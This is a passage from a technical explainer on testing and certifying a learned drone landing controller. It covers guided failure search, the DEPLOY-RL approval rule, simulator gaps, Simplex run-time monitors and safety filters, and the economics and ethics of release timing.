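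This sum is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. So if one situation is 100 times as likely as another to cause a failure, it should be tested ten times as often, relative to how often each occurs. Testing it 100 times as often would leave too few tests for the other situations.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. The table gives the number of episodes needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies.

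| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of three, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The time savings are smaller when the predictor's training time is included, with finding a failure 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The predictor saves less when estimating a failure rate than when finding a failure, because an estimate requires tests that cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

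The humanoid's training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran the same number of random episodes would still have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing no fall. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided estimates led the researchers to choose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

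This approach assumes that weak versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If the drone's policy learned to descend quickly only late in training, its earlier versions would provide no examples of failures caused by a fast descent. The DeepMind researchers suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and trusting the random result if it includes several failures.

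Rerunning the situations that caused failures in training is easier, and it took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the typical humanoid policy. But it found none in one policy, because that policy had learned to handle those situations and still had other weaknesses. The drone team could train a predictor on the failures from its eight training runs and from screening its 60 checkpoints, and should keep some new scenarios out of that data for the final estimate.

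### DEPLOY-RL and the decision to approve

Jang and colleagues designed DEPLOY-RL to turn a search for failures into one of three decisions: deploy the policy, do not deploy it, or abstain and leave the process to a conventional fallback controller. The methods above do not include a rule for deciding what to do with the result.

The operator first writes a "deployment contract". It fixes the mixture of conditions that the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure probability (5 percent by default) and the accepted risk of a wrong approval (10 percent). In the experiments, 70 percent of the mixture was normal operation and 30 percent was stress, such as noisy sensors, delays and drift. Each simulated run receives the score

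$$f=1-(0.5v+0.3c+0.2r)$$

where $v$ is the rate of rule violations, $c$ measures how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are, and $r$ is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A run with $v=0.1$, $c=0.3$ and $r=0.2$ would score 0.82 and pass, even though it broke the rules 10 percent of the time.

The procedure then has three steps.

1. A statistical model predicts the score under conditions that the program hasn't yet tried, and how uncertain each prediction is. The program prefers to test where the predicted score is close to 0.8, where the model is uncertain, and where the contract makes the conditions likely. If the model is already sure that the score is 0.95, another test there would not change the decision.
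2. A small neural network summarises these results as a risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. To find out how far it underestimates risk, Jang and colleagues apply it to 500 other policies that they have already classified as safe or unsafe using separate scenarios. The error is $1-\hat p$ for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. They sort the 500 errors from smallest to largest and take the 451st, which they call $q$.
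3. They add $q$ to the new policy's risk to obtain a cautious upper bound. If $\hat p+q$ is at most 0.05, the decision is to deploy. If $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05, the decision is not to deploy. Anything in between leads to abstention.

For example, if $q$ is 0.02, a policy with a risk of 0.01 is approved, one with 0.04 leads to abstention, and one with 0.20 is rejected.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Averaged over both, 4.4 percent of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6 percent of policies, and its search took 152 simulated runs on average. Removing the option to abstain raised the share of unsafe approvals to 16.4 percent, a larger increase than removing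 either the targeted search or the weighting by the contract caused.

In a separate comparison where every method had to decide on 85 percent of policies, DEPLOY-RL's figure was 4.8 percent and the closest alternative's was 7.2 percent. This comparison is probably a fairer measure of DEPLOY-RL's advantage.

### What an approval is worth

The 4.4 percent is a measurement, and the mathematical guarantee is weaker. It limits the chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved to 10 percent. If half of all policies were approved, one approved policy in five could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If fewer than 10 percent of policies were unsafe, approving every policy would satisfy it. The 88.6 percent includes rejections, so it isn't the share of policies that were approved.

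A 5 percent failure probability could also mean 50 dangerous landings a day across the drone fleet. Lowering the setting to one in 100,000 would not be enough, because developers would also have to classify the 500 calibration policies against the new limit. At 300,000 landings per policy, this would take 150 million landings, or 750 days in the drone's simulator. Training 500 policies would take even longer.

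The guarantee holds on average over policies drawn from the same source as the calibration policies, not for one particular controller. Jang and colleagues say that selecting among policies can invalidate it. The drone team chose its controller from 60 checkpoints for its good test results, so the guarantee would not apply unless the calibration policies had been selected the same way.

The method also depends on the contract describing the real conditions. Unsafe approvals rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent when the conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2 percent. Jang and colleagues say that their guarantees are relative to the simulator and that the method should not replace certification in aviation or medicine.

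The drone team can still use the parts that don't depend on these numbers. It can write down the distribution of winds and pads before testing, and let the verifiers answer "not shown to be safe" without proving that the controller is unsafe.

### How the simulator differs from the real drone

All the rates so far are rates in simulation. Some of the differences that could matter for the drone are as follows.

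| Difference | Example | Where it could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Commands reach the motors late when the onboard computer is busy | Simulation connected to the real computer |
| Wear | An old rotor gives less lift | Simulation with varied thrust, or flights with worn parts |
| Sensor fault | The height sensor misreads wet grass | Recorded sensor data, or deliberate faults |
| Other people | A child runs onto the pad | Staged field trials with dummies |

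*Randomised simulation* narrows the gap by varying what the engineers are unsure of. The simulator draws a new mass, rotor strength and sensor delay for each landing, as InnoCube's did with the satellite's moments of inertia. This also makes the tests cover more of the conditions the fleet might meet. But the measured failure rate depends on the ranges the engineers chose. Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 landings when the delay is above 80 milliseconds, and never otherwise. The controller just meets the target if such delays affect 1 percent of landings, but fails ten times too often if they affect 10 percent. More simulation can't show how common these delays are in service.

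In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, engineers connect the real flight computer, and sometimes real sensors and motors, to a simulator of everything else. This exposes timing faults and software that behaves differently on the onboard computer, but the tests run only in real time. If a landing takes 20 seconds, one test rig completes about 4,300 a day and would need ten weeks for 300,000. Feng and colleagues extended this approach by driving a real automated vehicle on test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic to what the vehicle detected. This tested the vehicle with real tyres, brakes and delays, without the danger of colliding with real traffic.

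Engineers can also train a neural network on recordings and use it as the simulator. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) warns that such simulators for robots tend to predict success for actions that lead to failure. A poor drone controller could therefore look excellent in simulation. The researchers compared two ways of adding the same number of failures to the training data. The rate of overoptimistic predictions was 66.9 percent when the added failures came from ordinary attempts, and 46.9 percent when they came from successful attempts altered partway through so that they failed.

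### Checking the simulator with a few real landings

Real landings can correct a simulated average if the testers repeat each one in the simulator under the same conditions. Suppose the drone lands 12 cm from the centre of the pad on average in 100,000 simulated landings. If the real error is 3 cm larger on average in 300 landings done both in reality and in the simulator, the corrected estimate is 15 cm.

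How much this saves depends on how well individual simulated results predict the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with plentiful simulation, the number of real tests needed for a given precision falls to about

$$(1-\rho^2)\times\text{the usual number}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about 80 percent, but one of 0.5 reduces it by only 25 percent.

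Luo and colleagues found that, for estimating a self-driving car's distance from other vehicles at intersections, 138 real scenes with matching simulations were as useful as about 807 real scenes alone. But for a four-legged robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, so the simulations were almost useless for this purpose. The correlation rose to 0.62 after the team used some of the real trials to learn a correction. The drone's policy was also trained in simulation, so its team should measure the correlation before counting on simulations to reduce the number of real trials needed.

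Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials of a robot arm when the correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.6 to 0.7, but no fewer when it was close to zero. They improved the match by averaging 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions. The drone team can't reproduce the exact wind of a real landing, but it could average simulated landings with slightly different gusts.

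Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues point out that average performance may miss what matters for safety. If none of the drone's 1,800 field landings in verification fails, and none of the matching simulations does either, the failure counts don't differ and there is nothing to correct. The true failure rate could still be up to 167 times the target.

The team can make better use of the field landings by checking events that are common enough to count. If 2 percent of simulated landings are more than 50 cm from the centre, about six of 300 field landings should be too. If the simulator were accurate, the chance of seeing fifteen or more would be about one in 700. A count that high would show that the simulator underestimates how often near misses happen, and would give the team good reason to doubt the simulated failure rate as well. A count close to six would be encouraging,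 but only about failures that develop from near misses of this kind.

### Why 1.5 days of simulated landings are not enough

Suppose dirt blocks the drone's height sensor in one landing in 5,000, and the controller crashes in half of those landings. This fault alone causes one dangerous failure in 10,000 landings, which is ten times the target rate and amounts to one crash every ten days across the fleet. If the simulator doesn't include blocked sensors, the controller can complete 300,000 simulated landings, or even 300 million, without a failure. The 1,800 field landings have only a 16 percent chance of including one of these crashes, so the first will probably happen after release.

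Once somebody adds the fault to the simulator, testers can find it easily. They can block the sensor in half of 200 simulated landings and expect about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0004, which is the real chance of a blocked sensor (one in 5,000) divided by the chance in the test (one in two), so the estimated crash rate is $50\times0.0004/200=0.0001$. The landings take about a minute and a half to simulate, but the estimate depends on the one-in-5,000 figure, which has to come from maintenance records or tests of the sensor.

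The verifiers will probably learn more from a day of talking to mechanics and pilots and reading old incident reports than from another 200,000 random landings. They can then use the faster methods to test how the controller handles each fault they learn about. If they find a dangerous one, retraining would restart the count of clean landings, so near the deadline it may be better to restrict where the drone flies or to have the fallback controller take over when the fault appears.

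## Fallback controllers and run-time monitors

Some dangerous faults will remain after training and testing, so the drone also has a fallback controller. The safety argument is based on the assumptions that the learned controller fails at most once in 1,000 landings and that the fallback recovers the drone in 99 percent of those failures.

Engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. A run-time monitor checks the machine while the learned controller operates it, and switches to the fallback controller before danger becomes unavoidable. Many designs follow the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s.

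### How Simplex works

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe three components:

1. The *advanced controller* operates the machine most of the time. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. The *baseline controller* is the fallback. It is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe, provided that it takes over in a suitable state. The set of suitable states is the *recoverable region*.
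3. The *switching logic* is the monitor. It gives control to the baseline controller whenever the machine is about to leave the recoverable region.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A drone one metre above the pad and descending at 3 metres a second hasn't hit anything, but it may be too late to brake. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a popular switching rule can switch too late. The rule simulates the learned controller a short way ahead and switches if the simulation reaches an unsafe state, but by then inertia and delays may have made an accident inevitable. The switch has to happen at the edge of the recoverable region.

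The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, balanced a real pendulum on a motorised arm and calculated an instability index, $x^{\mathsf T}Px$, where $x$ lists the two angles and two rotation speeds, measured from the balanced position, and $P$ is a fixed matrix. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, the edge of the estimated recoverable region, and returns control only when the index is below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

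### Upgrading a plant while it runs

Simplex began as a way to change control software without stopping a factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve the product. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the process.

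The usual protection, having several computers vote on each command, doesn't help with upgrades. New software on a minority of the computers is outvoted, so nothing improves, while a bug in software installed on a majority makes the system fail. Simplex lets the controllers differ and checks how the plant behaves instead of whether their commands agree. A new controller first receives live sensor data and calculates commands that aren't applied. Once its output has settled, it replaces the old controller.

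Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a pendulum whose software the audience could rewrite while it was running. People could insert any bug into the application, but their changes could only improve the control, not worsen it. Sha and colleagues said that, with three computers, the system could tolerate an "unlimited number" of application errors in the complex controller's software. Engineers later applied the same idea to neural networks, and some versions let the network keep training in service.

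The guarantee depends on a proof that the fallback is correct. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that in many papers the fallback is only assumed to be correct, which loses the guarantee.

### A switching test for the drone

Suppose the drone's fallback can brake at 4 m/s², and that 0.3 seconds pass between a bad reading and full braking. A touchdown at 0.5 m/s or less is safe. If the drone is descending at $v$ metres a second, the height it needs in order to slow down in time is

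$$d(v)=0.3\,v+\frac{v^2-0.5^2}{2\times4}$$

The first term is the distance the drone falls during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. The drone needs 0.4 metres at 1 m/s, 2.0 metres at 3 m/s, and 4.6 metres at 5 m/s. The monitor compares the height with $d(v)$ many times a second and switches away from the learned controller before the height falls below $d(v)$. At 0.5 m/s or less it does not switch, so that the drone can land.

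If the monitor waited until the drone was one metre up and still descending at 3 m/s, the drone would fall 0.9 metres before the brakes took effect. It would then hit the pad at about 2.9 m/s.

The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. If the learned controller cuts the motors at that moment, the drone gains 2.9 m/s and needs 5.7 metres instead of 2.0. Always requiring the larger height would interrupt many normal landings. It would be better to check each command before it reaches the motors and block any that would take the drone out of the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues left out this look-ahead because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but they advise designers to allow for it.

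### Switching compared with filtering

A *safety filter* can also change the learned command by only as much as safety requires. One kind uses a *barrier function* $h$, a number that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. On each control cycle the filter finds the command closest to the learned one that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall.

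For the drone, $h$ could be the spare height, the actual height minus the braking distance. Ignoring the delay, the condition requires braking of at least $4(1-\alpha h/v)$ m/s². With $\alpha=1$ per second and a descent at 3 m/s, the filter requires no braking at a spare height of 3 metres, 2 m/s² at 1.5 metres, and the full 4 m/s² at zero. At 1.5 metres, the filter would leave the learned policy's braking unchanged if it were 2.5 m/s², but would raise it to 2 m/s² if it were 1 m/s². A Simplex monitor would do nothing until the spare height reached zero, and would then brake at full strength.

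A *predictive safety filter* uses a model to plan a short way ahead on every cycle. Among the commands that still allow a safe plan, it chooses the one closest to the learned command. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used a simpler check for a simulated pendulum. Their program simulated one step under the learned command and then up to 100 steps under the fallback, and allowed the command only if the fallback could keep the pendulum within its limits.

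| Method | What the motors receive | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Switching at a region calculated in advance | The learned command or the fallback's | A verified fallback and a model that is good enough to map where it can recover |
| Switching after a simulation | The learned command or the fallback's | A fallback and a model that runs fast enough for every control cycle |
| Barrier filter | The nearest command that meets the condition | A barrier function and a model of how commands affect it |
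| Predictive filter | The first command of a safe plan | A model, a known safe end state and enough computing power to plan on every cycle |

All four methods need a model of the machine. Miller and colleagues add that barrier functions are hard to construct when engineers don't know in advance which states are unsafe, such as when somebody walks onto the pad. They instead train the switching rule by reinforcement learning, which needs no equations for the machine. The result still depends on the accuracy of the training simulator.

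The approximations in a proof usually make the recoverable region too small, so the fallback intervenes when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem while the controller is in service. When a learned command would lead to a state that hasn't been proved recoverable, the fallback takes over, and a program tries to prove that the fallback could also have recovered from that state. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the state to the region and the monitor allows it next time. If the proof fails, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the machine back.

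### How a filter changes what the policy learns

A filter can also operate during training, which prevents accidents but may leave the policy dependent on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to test for this dependence. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another without breaking speed limits. Policies trained with one type of filter and no penalty for triggering it docked in 92 percent of attempts with the filter on and 34 percent with it off.

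The results with a second type of filter were less obvious. The figures below are averages over ten random seeds, all trained with PPO.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a speed limit per attempt, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
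| Filter, penalty for triggering it | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter, policy learns from the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The policies in the third row docked almost as well without the filter, but they broke a speed limit on two-thirds of their steps. Penalising policies for triggering the filter almost eliminated these violations, although with the first type of filter, even the penalised policies' success rate fell from 73 to 46 percent when the filter was off. Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalising violations or, if training itself has to be safe, training with a filter and penalising its interventions.

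This matters for the drone because the calculation multiplies two failure rates. If the team measures the learned controller with the fallback on, the fallback has already prevented some failures, so the calculation would count its 99 percent twice. The team should measure the learned controller's failure rate in simulation with the fallback off.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from training with an override. The policies chose both a command and how long to hold it, and longer holds earned more reward. On three simulated machines, removing the override and its penalty from training shortened the average hold by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The researchers removed both together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. When they kept the safety rule only as an adjustable penalty, the violation rate reached 35 percent on a simplified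 quadrotor, whereas there were no violations with the override.

### Simplex on real machines

Nesti and colleagues also fitted Simplex to a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The network and the fallback controller ran on one computer but under separate operating systems, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side wouldn't stop the fallback. The monitor used a laser scanner to define three zones around the rover. In the first it limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, in the second to 1 m/s, and in the third it stopped the rover until an operator confirmed that the rover could continue.

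To test the zones, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command to drive at a wall at about 3 m/s, and the rover stopped in time. It also stopped when someone threw a cardboard box in front of it. When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover finished the course. These tests show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often it fails.

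The monitor also switches to the fallback controller if the neural network's output arrives late. On the pendulum, the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

### When the learned controller's quality still matters

If the proof holds, the machine will stay safe however badly the learned controller performs. But the proof covers a model of the machine, and the real machine can behave differently from the model for several reasons.

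**The model can be wrong.** If worn rotors reduce the drone's thrust by 15 percent, its maximum braking falls from 4 to 2 m/s², because most of the thrust goes to holding the drone up. A drone that switches at 2.0 metres while descending at 3 m/s will land at about 2.2 m/s, more than four times the safe speed. A good learned controller would rarely get that close to the limit.

In Haroon and colleagues' most realistic test, a simulated quadrotor moving in three dimensions, the safety proof did not hold for the fallback, which was unstable at the chosen update interval. Errors grew by about 19 percent per update in the simplified model. The trained policy never triggered the fallback, even when the quadrotor's mass was 30 percent higher or lower than expected, so safety in those tests came from the learned controller alone.

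**The two controllers can share a faulty sensor.** The previous section described dirt that blocks the drone's height sensor and causes one crash in 10,000 landings. If the fallback uses the same sensor, it may not prevent any of those crashes, and the drone will fail ten times too often however well the fallback handles everything else. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a general version of this for self-driving cars. Their monitor checks for obstacles that the learned detector has missed. Suppose both rely on the same earlier processing step. If a fault there corrupts the monitor with probability $f_3$, and a missed obstacle leads to danger with probability $f_1$, the chance of danger when both the step and the detector fail is

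$$f_1\times f_3$$

It would be zero with separate inputs. Bansal and colleagues do let the monitor use the learned lane detector, which works independently of the obstacle detector, so that the car doesn't brake for objects in other lanes. This leaves the car less protected if both detectors fail together. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

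**There may be no safe state to go to.** Bansal and colleagues' earlier design could only bring the car to a complete stop, which is not always safe in traffic. The drone's fallback can climb away and try again, but each attempt uses battery power, so a drone that aborts every approach may avoid hitting anyone only until its battery runs out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework addresses this type of problem by checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission with its remaining budget.

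**Switching can cause accidents** because a sudden manoeuvre can be dangerous. Uber's engineers gave this reason for disabling their car's emergency braking. Suppose the drone's monitor takes over needlessly in 1 percent of landings, and each takeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a dangerous failure. Those takeovers alone would cause one dangerous failure in 100,000 landings, which is all the target allows.

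### Why a monitor can't be assessed on its own

It is tempting to measure the learned controller's failure rate once, measure the share of failures that the monitor prevents once, and combine them:

$$\text{accident rate}=\text{controller's failure rate}\times(1-\text{share prevented})$$

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory" because the share of failures that the monitor prevents depends on which failures the controller produces. As training removes the easy failures, the remaining ones may be those that the monitor handles worst.

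One experiment used five checkpoints of a simulated self-driving car's controller, each on the same 2,400 trips. The car first drove each trip without a monitor, and any crash was recorded. Each trip that ended in a crash was then replayed with the monitor allowed to brake during the last two seconds before the crash.

With twice the normal number of other vehicles and no monitor, the second checkpoint crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the fifth crashed 0.51 times, or 26 percent less often. But the monitor prevented 75 percent of the second checkpoint's crashes and only 60 percent of the fifth's, so with the monitor on, the fifth crashed 18 percent more often than the second. Across all traffic levels, combining the fifth checkpoint's failure rate with the monitor's earlier score would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 percent.

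The car crashed far too often for real use, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. The experiment also left out crashes that the monitor might cause. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4 to 1 percent of time steps. At ten steps a second, even 0.5 percent means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

The same thing could happen to the drone. Suppose further training halves the learned controller's failure rate to one in 2,000 landings, but the share of those failures that the fallback rescues drops from 99 to 97 percent. The drone would then have a dangerous failure once in about 67,000 landings and miss its safety target. When the team compares checkpoints in week 6, it should therefore also test the best ones with the fallback on.

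### What a fallback makes easier to show

The usual reply to these objections is that a fallback was never meant to remove the need for evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a fallback's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority to situations where the safety assumptions hold, not making the controller verifiable. Engineers still have to justify those assumptions, but this is easier than predicting what a neural network will do with every possible input.

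To rule out hard landings, the drone team would need to show that:

- the drone can brake at 4 m/s² with the heaviest parcel, the most worn rotors and the weakest battery that it may fly with;
- full braking always begins within 0.3 seconds;
- the fallback has its own accurate height sensor;
- the fallback can land or climb away safely once it has slowed the drone.

The first two are measurements, so each test provides more information than a pass or fail. If 50 braking tests under the worst permitted conditions average 4.6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, the team has a comfortable margin. Fifty landings without a crash would provide very little evidence of safety. The braking margin could still disappear in a condition that nobody tested, such as ice on the rotors.

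This also limits how far Terrosi and colleagues' result applies. Their monitor had no proven recoverable region and missed about a quarter of crashes even with the early checkpoints, so its score depended on the mix of failures. A fallback that can stop any descent from inside its recoverable region works regardless of which policy caused the descent. The learned controller's quality then matters for failures that the proof doesn't cover, such as a touchdown outside the pad if the monitor checks only height and speed.

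The team can test the fallback with a deliberately bad controller, as Nesti and colleagues did with their rover. It can set an imaginary floor 20 metres above the ground, command a fast descent and check that the drone slows to 0.5 m/s before reaching the floor. At five descents per flight, 100 flights would be enough for the 500 consecutive rescues the schedule requires. These tests would miss the effects of air close to the ground. They also wouldn't show that the fallback rescues 99.4 percent of the learned controller's own failures, because the team would have chosen the faults. To check that figure, the team would have to collect real failures of the frozen controller in simulation and replay them with the fallback on.

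## Deciding to release and extending operation in stages

Suppose that by the end of week 12 the drone's frozen controller has passed its simulated test and made 1,800 field landings without a dangerous failure, and the fallback has stopped 500 staged descents in a row. The company still can't be sure that the drone meets its target of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 landings. It has to decide whether to release the drone at full scale, test for longer, or start with a small fleet.

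### Release as a cost problem

Goel and Okumoto published the first solution to the software release problem in 1980, and Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate it. A program starts with $a$ faults, and testing finds the remaining ones at a constant rate $b$ per fault. If $m(t)$ is the expected number found by day $t$, then

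$$\frac{dm}{dt}=b\,(a-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m(t)=a\,(1-e^{-bt})$$

Fixing a fault costs $c_1$ during testing and $c_2$ after release, and each day of testing costs $c_3$. If the program stays in use until day $T$, releasing it on day $t$ costs

$$C(t)=c_1m(t)+c_2\,[m(T)-m(t)]+c_3t$$

One more day of testing finds about $abe^{-bt}$ faults and saves $c_2-c_1$ on each. Testing is worth continuing until that saving falls to the cost of the day, which happens at

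$$t^*=\frac1b\ln\frac{ab\,(c_2-c_1)}{c_3}$$

Suppose the drone's conventional software starts with 40 faults, and testing finds about 5 percent of the remaining faults each day. A fix costs \$1,000 before release and \$50,000 afterwards, and testing costs \$10,000 a day. The best release date is then day 46, when about four faults remain. Testing on that day would find 0.2 faults on average, and fixing them before release would save \$10,000, which equals the cost of the day's testing.

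The best release date depends heavily on the cost of a failure in service. If each remaining fault eventually costs \$5 million because it injures somebody, the best date moves to day 138, well past the end of the 12-week window on day 84. On day 84, another day of testing would still save about \$150,000, or 15 times its cost. A company that enters only repair costs in the formula will therefore release much too early.

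Even with the right prices, the formula can give a poor release time during testing, when much of the fault record is still missing. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied it to a data set of 397 software faults, refitting the model as the faults appeared. The cheapest release time was after 79,397 units of testing. Releasing when the formula first indicated, at 30,500 units, would have cost 21 percent more. Waiting for another 20 updates, 500 units apart, would have cut the excess cost to about 5 percent.

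A learned controller also violates the model's assumption that faults are separate and that engineers can remove them one by one. Retraining a neural network to handle gusts can change how it lands in calm air. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn that repairs to machine-learning systems might only make the failure probability go up and down, without lasting improvement.

The model also assumes that testing will eventually find every fault, but testing in a simulator can't find faults that the simulator leaves out. The count of new failures can level off while those faults remain. Once the team has frozen the controller, testing no longer removes faults, so another week of testing is useful only if the result could change the decision to release.

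### Release now and patch later

Delay also loses revenue. If each day of waiting costs the drone company \$20,000 in lost deliveries as well as \$10,000 in testing, the best release date in the original example moves from day 46 to day 24, and the number of faults left rises from four to twelve.

Being able to send out updates makes early release even more attractive. *Sell First, Fix Later*, an economic model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), is based on the fact that a patch costs about the same to produce however many customers receive it. A \$50,000 patch costs \$500 per drone in a fleet of 100 and \$5 per drone in a fleet of 10,000. A vendor with a larger market therefore has more reason to release a buggier product early and repair it later.

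In this model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers would benefit from having the product sooner. Under competition, the firm with the more valuable product releases earlier than the monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm also invests more in patching.

This reasoning works when the people who suffer from the bugs also benefit from the early release. Someone can buy an unfinished word processor and get months of extra use, or wait for the next version. A pedestrian hit by a delivery drone may never have ordered anything from the company, and a later software update can't undo the injury. The cost formula omits people's vulnerability, voluntariness and consent, which *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues should be taken into account in decisions about exposing road users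 to risk.

Including compensation in $c_2$ would delay release, but the company would still be choosing the risk on other people's behalf. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn developers against justifying unreasonably low safety goals by saying that later updates will fix the bugs.

### The argument that waiting costs lives

A stronger case for early release concerns the people whom a delay would harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of when to introduce self-driving cars. Their argument depends on four premises:

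1. Human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016.
2. Self-driving cars are already somewhat safer than the average human driver when they are introduced.
3. They improve faster in wide use than in small test fleets, because developers learn from the extra miles.
4. People adopt them, and no early crash causes a backlash that stops the industry.

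Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. Introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect, in all of the scenarios in the long term and in most of them in the short term. For example, cars that go on sale in 2020 when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, and become about 90 percent safer by 2035, save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, they save 580,000.

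The history of airbags gives this argument some support. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that airbags killed 320 people in the US up to 2009 and saved about 50,000 up to 2017. Early designs endangered some occupants, and manufacturers improved them while airbags were already in use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an interest in faster adoption, but the airbag figures come from elsewhere. However, airbags mostly endanger the same group of people they protect, while self-driving cars may endanger a different group.

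Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that early release can transfer risk from future road users to present ones. It can also transfer risk between groups, as in an example they quote from another researcher, where a car kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. That car saves 900 lives overall and may still be unacceptable. A defender of early release could correctly reply that waiting also has victims, the people whom human drivers will kill in the meantime. The distribution of harm is therefore a reason to protect pedestrians during the release rather than to wait for perfection.

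The study assumes that the cars will improve. RAND explains that its model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve. The agreement among 500 scenarios therefore shows that the conclusion holds for many rates of improvement, but not that any of those rates is realistic.

A system with a good overall safety record can still have faults that repairs haven't removed. Waymo's cars have 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, according to company data cited in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. But some faults have persisted. Waymo sent out an update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations now under investigation happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving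 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The premise that the cars are safer at release is the hardest to establish. Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assumed everyone would know exactly how safe the cars were at release. Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted method for finding this out. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, far short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Comparisons also depend on where the cars drive. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest.

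Uncertainty can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a new car is 10 percent safer than human drivers, and a 20 percent chance that it is five times as dangerous. The expected harm, relative to human drivers, is

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times5=1.72$$

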